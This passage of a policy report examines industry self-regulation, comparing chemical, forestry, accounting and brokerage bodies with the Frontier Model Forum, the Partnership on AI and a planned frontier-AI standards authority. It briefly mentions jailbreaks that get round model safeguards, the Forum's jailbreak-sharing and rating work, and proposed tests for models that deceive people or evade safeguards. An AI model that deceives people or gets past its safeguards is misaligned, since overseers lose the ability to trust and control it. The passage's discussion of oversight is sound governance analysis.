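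The main weakness is self-selection. Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data don't capture, perhaps because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by using information about each firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, which makes its Louisiana plant more likely to be in the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. Comparing plants on this basis removes much of the bias, provided that firms don't copy cleaner technology from one plant to another.

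An early draft of the study reported no reduction in pollution for a given size of plant. The final version estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The estimate evidently depends on the data and the model, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution.

Responsible Care began to require outside checks in 2005, which allows the before-and-after comparison that is missing for ICANN's 2016 reform. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants, some of them outside the programme, from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years and detected no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed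 a small benefit, but auditing companies against a code that sets no pollution targets may not reduce pollution.

The association now advertises the audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) states that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 plants, and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 per cent, while the number of plants reporting them rose by 14 per cent. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of this the programme caused.

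### Forty initiatives, and the ones nobody counts

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the research organisation MSI Integrity, draws on a decade of research into 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set international standards affecting human rights. MSI Integrity chose initiatives that had both a multi-stakeholder board and a way of checking on members, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. It examined their standards, checks, what they did for people with complaints, and any evidence of results.

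According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MSI Integrity report finds corporate oversight initiatives fail to detect remedy abuses* (2020), the review concluded that voluntary regulation is not enough to detect abuses, hold companies to account or give victims a remedy, even when campaign groups take part. If so, giving campaigners seats on a governance body does not by itself give that body power over companies.

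The review's weakness is that it judges the initiatives against their goals instead of comparing their industries with similar ones that have no initiative. An initiative could miss most abuses and still be better than nothing. For this reason, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* warned against dismissing these bodies too quickly.

Studies of existing bodies can also suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose 100 private bodies face a crisis, and half share votes with outsiders while the other half keep control. A researcher who studies the bodies that still exist ten years later will miss any that failed.

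| | Shared votes | Kept control |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Still exist ten years later | 10 | 40 |
| Still exist and have wide acceptance | 8 | 20 |
| Success rate among survivors | 80% | 50% |
| Success rate among all that started | 16% | 40% |

Most of the bodies that shared votes collapsed, perhaps because their funders left, and a body that did the same would have had only a 16 per cent chance of success. The researcher would still conclude that sharing votes works better, because 80 per cent of the survivors that shared votes have wide acceptance.

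Shaw and Hill's sample has this problem because it contains only large wikis. They followed how wikis changed as they grew, so they didn't mistake old differences between wikis for new ones, but the sample still left out wikis that failed to grow. If closed leadership drives contributors away, many of the most oligarchic wikis would have stayed small and been left out. If open leadership leads to endless arguments, the same could be true of the most democratic ones. The bias could therefore run in either direction.

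The case histories are more exposed to survivorship bias. ICANN, the FSC, SFI, PEFC, the FASB, the IASB and the Wikimedia Foundation all still exist. The main exceptions are America's first two accounting boards, which are remembered largely because a successful board replaced them. A certification scheme that gave campaigners half the votes and lost all its companies within two years would probably have left few records.

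### Where the numbers and the histories disagree

Moog and colleagues argued that market pressure would keep the FSC from threatening how the timber industry makes money, whatever its voting rules. The coded standards offer some evidence against this, because the FSC's American rules became more demanding and more expensive for companies while SFI was competing for the same forests. But the United States has few of the tropical forests that most concerned Moog and colleagues, and the data end nine years before members relaxed the rule on intact forests. The chambers may protect strict rules better where companies can afford to follow them.

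The evidence on accounting conflicts more sharply. Büthe and Mattli, whose survey closed in February 2008, concluded that states play little part in making international standards, yet that October the EU forced the IASB to change a rule within a week. Even before then, about half of the few surveyed European firms that had asked the EU to act for them thought it worked, whereas 70 per cent of the American firms that had tried Congress thought it didn't. Companies and experts probably shape most standards, while governments rarely intervene but can win when they do. A study that averages over many standards will therefore mostly reflect cases in which governments did not intervene.

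The two kinds of evidence on Wikipedia are consistent once administrators are distinguished from other volunteers. Shaw and Hill described administrators as a group that tends to close itself off as a wiki grows. In the Fram dispute, the Wikimedia Foundation backed down largely because administrators were ready to stop work. Concentrating power in administrators leaves ordinary editors with less say, but it may also allow volunteers to stand up to the foundation. If the foundation spread administrators' work across thousands of editors, each wiki might become more democratic, but volunteers might find it harder to resist the foundation.

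## The Frontier Model Forum and earlier AI consortia

The Frontier Model Forum has no outside members whose influence researchers could measure. Its six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) fill every board seat and fund its work. An older AI consortium, the Partnership on AI, gives half its board seats to non-profits, but one campaign group left in 2020 because it had not seen the companies change. Neither body can order a company to do anything, so it is debatable how much legitimacy either needs.

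### Six companies and their policy staff

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum says it has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards for safe and secure frontier AI, to advance the science, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

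The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its board consists of one representative from each member, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives their jobs:

| Company | Director's job title |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
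| Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

The Frontier Model Forum presents itself as a technical body, but at least four of the six people who oversee it work on policy or public affairs, and none has a title that suggests running a safety research team.

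The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is $500,000 per member if all six paid the same. The Forum spent only about half of its 2024 revenue, according to the tax filing summarised by Siviq.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also requires the company to publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release. The company must also support outside research and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The published criteria include no penalty for a member that later weakens its safety review.

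The Forum has loosened its definition of a frontier model since 2023. Originally, a model had to exceed the most advanced existing models, which few companies could claim at any one time. Now it has to outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best current model. The Forum says it wanted to include more companies, but as of June 2026 its six members had not changed since May 2024.

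### The advisory board that never appeared

The founders promised outsiders a role. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), said the Forum would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds. The founders also planned to consult civil society and governments about the Forum's design.

More than three years later, the Forum's account of its governance mentions only the operating board, and its annual report lists no advisers. The advisory board was probably never formed, though it would have had no vote and the companies would have given up very little by creating it. Even SFI had an outside review panel while the timber industry's trade association still ran it.

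### Reports, warnings and grants

Much of the Forum's work concerns frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will manage the worst risks from its models. The company names the risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

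Defining the thresholds is the hard part. If a company promises extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, it still has to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is too much, and which test will measure that help. A lenient answer to any of these could let the company release the model without the safeguards. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, many of them on such questions.

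In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three things:

- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", techniques that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make chemical weapons

A company that receives a warning may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This should make companies less afraid that a rival will use their warnings to build a better product. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum planned a trial with other frontier companies.

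Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) noted that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing works. Some secrecy is necessary, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the progress update also omits how many warnings members exchanged and how quickly they fixed the problems, figures that would help attackers much less.

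The Forum also controls the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 with $12 million. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One of them, SecureBio, developed a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The companies' own association was now choosing who got money to study the dangers of its members' products. The Forum doesn't seem to have sought this power, and little of the money is left. Still, it could have found another outside manager, and researchers who hope for a grant may now be less willing to criticise its members.

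The Forum's latest project is a system for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, the range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The combined score places the jailbreak in a tier, so that companies can fix the most dangerous ones first. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will review them "in consultation with our members", so the companies will help decide which criticisms of their own work to accept.

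### Half the seats at the Partnership on AI

Technology companies also started the Partnership on AI, in 2016, but they shared its board with outsiders. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of its work on AI-generated media, names the founders as Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM, with Apple joining the following year. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The first board had six directors from each group.

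Seats on the Partnership's board carry less power than they appear to. Directors approve its budget-level strategy and new partners, but they don't decide what its projects conclude, so a company's director can't bury research that would hurt profits and a non-profit's director can't push through a tougher recommendation. The recommendations are also voluntary, so even a united board could not make a company follow them.

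Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". It resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult campaigners regularly.

The letter also described a disagreement that redesigning the board could not have settled. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technology that enables mass surveillance. Several of the Partnership's founding companies had sold facial recognition software. Members disagreed so widely about such questions that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions.

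Some of those companies did change course in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. This supports Access Now's complaint, because public pressure probably influenced the companies more than anything that happened at the Partnership.

One resignation doesn't show that most campaigners had given up on the Partnership on AI. *Regulating Reality* acknowledged frustration with the Partnership's closeness to industry, but noted that most of its partners came from civil society and that many wanted to work with companies. The Partnership's annual report for 2025 lists more than 100 partners, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the free speech group Article 19, and all the Forum's members except Anthropic.

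The Partnership has more money than the Forum and a broader range of donors. It spent $1.5 million more than it raised in 2023, then raised $9.0 million and spent $8.4 million in 2024, according to the Partnership on AI's *2024 990 form* (2026). In 2025 companies provided 53 per cent of its revenue and philanthropy the rest. Companies don't attach their main gifts to particular projects, which makes it harder for them to buy a conclusion, but a dissatisfied company could still stop giving. American accounting firms had the same power over the FASB before a compulsory fee funded it.

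In 2026 the BBC's head of research and development succeeded an Apple research director as chair of the board. One of the two new vice-chairs works for the bank Capital One and the other founded the AI Equity Lab. The founding companies therefore no longer hold the top posts, though the rule of equal seats is unchanged.

### Little power has moved

The Forum has never faced the kind of crisis that forced ICANN or the FASB to restructure, but the four questions about redesigns can also apply to a new body.

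| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it? | Government pressure for shared safety practices | Companies' wish to work with critics and academics |
| Who drew it up? | The four founding companies | Companies, non-profits and academics, by its own account |
| What has moved since? | Board seats for Amazon and Meta; control of the AI Safety Fund | The chair, but not the balance of seats |
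| What dispute tested it? | None in public | Facial recognition, after which Access Now left |

The dates make it fairly clear that a commitment to the White House prompted the Forum. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including all four founders, made voluntary safety commitments, one of which was to establish or join a forum for shared standards. The founders announced the Forum five days later. Black's theory suggests that its design should have favoured governments most, because the companies had most reason to worry about them. Governments got a convenient source of technical advice, while campaigners, whom the companies needed less, got the promise of an advisory board.

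The changes since then have all favoured companies. Amazon and Meta gained seats but no outsiders did, and management of the fund moved from an independent manager to the members' association. No member has publicly fought a Forum decision and lost, perhaps because the Forum has not asked any member to do anything expensive.

### Does a body that binds nobody need legitimacy?

One could argue that the Forum's closed board matters little because nobody has to follow its advice. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body has no legal authority over companies that stay outside it, or over people who modify openly available models. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are outside the Forum. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind even them.

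The Forum also looks weak beside older industry bodies. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concluded that the Forum had "a very long way to go" before it resembled this institute. Some of its founders may agree. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies are planning a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

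The Forum's advice can shape what companies do without binding them. Under its safety framework, OpenAI takes feedback from the Forum, among others, when it decides which risks to track. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this passage but gives OpenAI a score of only 10 per cent for sharing information with other companies and governments, because the framework treats them as sources of advice without specifying what OpenAI will tell them. The Forum therefore seems to have some influence on its members' policies, though it has not made the members more accountable to anyone.

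The Frontier Model Forum's ideas have reached public standard setters. NIST, the US standards agency, hosts a summary of the Forum's work on reporting incidents. INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology, has a project to turn frontier AI frameworks into a formal standard. The Forum's executive director cited this project in testimony to Congress.

The evidence that the Forum has shaped legislation is weaker. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", the Forum's usual term. The shared wording is consistent with the Forum having influenced the law, but doesn't prove it. The law defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, whereas the Forum compares models with older ones. Governments had also asked companies for such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

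The Forum does advise on what laws should contain. Its May 2026 brief recommends that anyone defining which AI incidents companies must report consult the companies that will have to report them. This is sensible, since a vague definition could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. It also gives companies a say in which of their failures they must report to the government, and the brief doesn't recommend consulting the people those failures might harm.

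A month later, Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating entirely new ones. The advice may be right, because trust takes time to build, but it would also protect the Forum's position, since the Forum operates one of those channels.

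Shared definitions could bring some benefit even if companies write them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the laboratories' safety policies as failing on legitimacy because each company defines safety, tests itself and interprets the results. It also cites a finding that the policies have no common threshold for a dangerous capability. The Forum could help supply one, which would make it easier to compare companies and notice when one fell behind, although the companies would still be jointly setting their own test.

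The argument that the Forum binds nobody is convincing for its exchange of jailbreaks, which mainly concerns the six companies involved, but less so for its thresholds and incident definitions, which a standards committee or a legislature could adopt and apply to everyone. When the EU made the international accounting board's rules compulsory, European governments had no say in choosing the board's trustees. If governments start to rely on the Forum's definitions, outsiders will be in a similar position unless they get seats first.

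## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the brokers' regulator it copies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have a broader role than the Frontier Model Forum. It would write rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan, as reporters have described it, does not include an equivalent supervisor for the new authority.

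### Hassabis's proposal and the federal draft

The idea comes from the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In July 2026 Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body with federal oversight, which would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, and weaker models are exempt.
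2. The developer voluntarily hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

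Industry would pay most of the cost. The laboratories would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but did not say how many seats they would have or who would choose them.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end". Other AI executives liked the idea, but not all of them wanted the same kind of body. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

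The Trump administration was considering a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes a draft plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had changed another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, so they had reason to want a regulator with predictable procedures. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, or how the SEC would oversee two companies that were still privately held.

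In early August the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how it would review new models, but it kept the resulting rules private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

The plan for a supervised body then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had won too little support inside the administration. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. Both explanations could be true. The summary adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

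### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, unnamed people told The Information that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

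These sources described four functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group also had not settled how to divide the work, who could join the Authority or, it seems, what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

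Candidates under discussion for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of them had not been formally approached. The list suggests the companies want both Republicans and Democrats to accept the Authority, but appointing a well-known chair would not give outsiders a vote.

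By early December the companies did not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any other members. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies agreed a separate set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sit on the Forum's board, are not among them.

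Each company will mostly police itself under the voluntary AI accord, although Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord includes no penalties (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*), and at first it had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out some deadlines that the companies and the White House agreed to on 3 December.

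| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it is keeping its promises |

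The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord gives the Authority a clearer purpose, because six companies will soon need auditors and nobody has agreed what an AI safety audit should cover. But the companies have promised to hire those auditors before the Authority is likely to be ready to certify any. Each company will apparently choose its own auditors, an arrangement campaigners have criticised at the FSC for more than twenty years. If the Authority later sets stricter qualifications, it may have to reject auditors its founders already use.

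The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had objected to a federal regulator. Both companies might accept common audit rules but not want three competitors to write them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, which the Authority could supply. The companies may instead decide that the accord is enough and drop the Authority.

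The government may not leave the matter to them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines. He chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

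### How brokers came to police themselves

FINRA's predecessor had a government supervisor from the start. In the 1930s thousands of American dealers traded shares and bonds by telephone instead of on an exchange, and the SEC had too few staff to inspect them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations to write and enforce rules for their members. Each association had to register with the SEC, which could review its rules and penalties. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

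The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Federal law gave dealers a strong commercial reason to join by letting the association bar members from offering trade discounts to outsiders. If a bond sold for $100 to the public and $98 to dealers who qualified for the discount, a member could make $2 by reselling it, while a non-member had to pay $100 and made nothing. From the mid-1960s, the SEC directly regulated dealers who stayed out. In 1983, Congress required nearly every firm that traded with the public to join.

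In 1971 the NASD opened an electronic market, Nasdaq. It now ran a market and also policed the dealers who made money there.

### The missing eighths

At that time dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. A dealer might offer to buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20⅛, keeping the difference, called the spread. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers hardly ever used prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths, so the spread was at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

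It is hard to see why dozens of competing dealers would all avoid prices in odd eighths without some kind of understanding. When newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the most popular shares began using odd eighths almost at once.

The Justice Department and the SEC began investigating. That November the NASD appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its structure. In September 1995 the committee recommended separating regulation from the market and giving the public more seats. The NASD put regulation and the market into separate subsidiaries the following year.

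The SEC reported in August 1996 that the NASD had known about the pricing habit for years without investigating it properly, and that the big dealers had too much influence over how it enforced its rules. Meanwhile, the NASD had energetically pursued small firms whose rapid trading cost those dealers money. The SEC censured the NASD, made it spend $100 million on better enforcement over five years, and required at least half of its board to come from outside the industry. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

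This case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. Investors plainly wanted narrower spreads, the NASD's inaction benefited dealers, and investigators had recordings of traders pressuring each other over prices. The Rudman committee's main reform came after the SEC had begun its investigation but before it reached a verdict, so the NASD probably restructured because it feared something worse.

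Two outsiders uncovered the problem using published prices. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the Authority, because they can't examine models that laboratories have not released.

### The 2007 merger and FINRA's powers

The NASD gradually sold Nasdaq, completing the separation in 2006. In July 2007 it took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms and renamed itself FINRA.

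The merger also changed how member firms elected governors. Under the old bylaws each firm had one vote, so the many small firms could outvote the big ones. The new bylaws divided the industry's seats by firm size. The NASD paid each member $35,000 when the merger went through. A small firm sued, arguing that the NASD had misled members about why it could not pay them more. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 2011 because self-regulatory organisations are immune from such lawsuits when they carry out regulatory work.

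FINRA's board normally has 22 governors:

- 11 public governors, whom the board appoints
- three governors elected by small firms, one by medium-sized firms and three by large firms
- three other industry governors, whom the board appoints
- the chief executive

Public governors must outnumber industry governors, but investors don't elect the public governors. The board in effect chooses half of its own successors, as the IASB's trustees do.

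FINRA has a little over 3,000 member firms, whose fees provide much of its income. It writes rules, inspects firms, licenses brokers and watches trading for manipulation. It can fine or suspend a member, expel a firm or bar a person from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. A member that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

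The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. It can also change the rules itself, cancel a penalty, remove FINRA's officers or withdraw its registration. It therefore has more formal control over FINRA than over the FASB, whose individual standards it doesn't have to approve.

A federal appeals court insisted on this supervision in November 2024, when it ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA had tried to do so through a fast procedure. The court reasoned that expulsion would probably put Alpine out of business, and that the Constitution limits how far a private body can use government power without a public agency's approval. It let the rest of the case against Alpine continue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the firm's appeal in June 2025.

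The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private regulator that Congress created in 2020, had a similar problem. An appeals court struck down the law behind it in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission more control within weeks, but courts later disagreed about whether this was enough.

These cases concern powers that come from a law. A voluntary Authority could expel a member under its own contract without raising the same constitutional question. If Congress later made the Authority's tests compulsory, as Hassabis wanted, Congress would probably also have to give a public agency real control over the Authority's decisions.

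### FINRA and the Authority compared

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Maloney Act and later laws | The United States would establish it | None |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, by an unnamed agency | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
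| Board | Public governors outnumber industry | Would include independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported; candidates discussed for top posts |
| Money | Largely members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Main penalty | Expulsion or a ban | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not reported |
| What it checks | Firms, brokers and trading | Models, before release | Undecided whether it will test models itself |

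Hassabis's proposal was fairly similar to FINRA, the brokers' regulator. The reported plan keeps the industry's role but drops compulsory membership and a public authority's power to overrule the body. Without these, it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, whose members reduced their pollution no faster than other firms.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Authority because FINRA has had almost 90 years to develop. But FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, already had a law and a supervisor when it opened in 1939.

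### The case for a private body

The laboratories can argue that nobody else is ready. Congress has not created a regulator, the White House dropped or delayed its own, and CAISI may be too small. A private body could start within months and pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work at the laboratories. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every three months, which would be very fast for a government agency. In 1938 the SEC likewise needed the dealers' help because it had too few inspectors.

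Some people outside the companies also prefer a private body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, argued for independent standard setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. An agency that answers to a president could favour some companies or punish others. That is a good reason to keep the body at some distance from the White House, but not a reason to let the companies control it. FINRA is somewhat independent of both the White House and the firms it regulates.

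The companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, so any regulator would depend on them for information and probably for staff. This is a reason to consult them and to pay technical experts well, but a weaker reason to let the companies choose the board. Members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) also come largely from the industry, but they have to leave their employers.

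### Who pays, and who gets tested

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accepted that a body modelled on FINRA could work but listed five problems its designers had to solve.

1. Independence: companies would be paying for their own evaluation, as banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Even a board with a public majority can drift towards the industry's view.
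2. National security: the body would learn dangerous secrets about every leading model, so foreign spies would want to get into it.
3. Legitimacy: allied governments may not accept an American body funded by industry, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
4. Access and talent: evaluators can now see only what a company agrees to show them, and most of the experts work for companies.
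5. Measurement: tests become too easy, their results are uncertain, and a model can change after it passes.

Their first recommendation was to separate three jobs: defining what counts as safe, providing shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Money from outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while companies could pay for the equipment. This would address the most direct form of influence, in which a company threatens to stop paying for a standard it dislikes. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the FASB, would also remove that threat, but only a law could impose it.

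Even a separately funded evaluator will hesitate to embarrass OpenAI if it needs OpenAI's permission to see each model. FINRA's inspectors don't have this problem because a broker that refuses to hand over records can lose its right to trade.

Other AI developers worry more about being shut out. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them.

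Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have particular reasons to worry. Hassabis wanted laboratories to help fix serious flaws found after release. Google can change a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer can't recall or repair copies that other people have downloaded. A seemingly neutral rule could therefore be easy for developers of closed models to meet and nearly impossible for developers of open ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they would gain if such a rule removed cheaper competitors. Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that industries will seek rules of this kind.

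Open models might also deserve stricter tests before release, because nobody can withdraw them. It is hard to tell a justified rule from a self-serving one, and people will be less inclined to trust that judgment if only closed-model companies make it. Hassabis proposed seats for open-source representatives, but it is unclear whether the Authority's planners have kept them. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, according to The Information's sources, though they could come under the rules later if their models crossed the threshold. They might then have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

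### What antitrust law would allow

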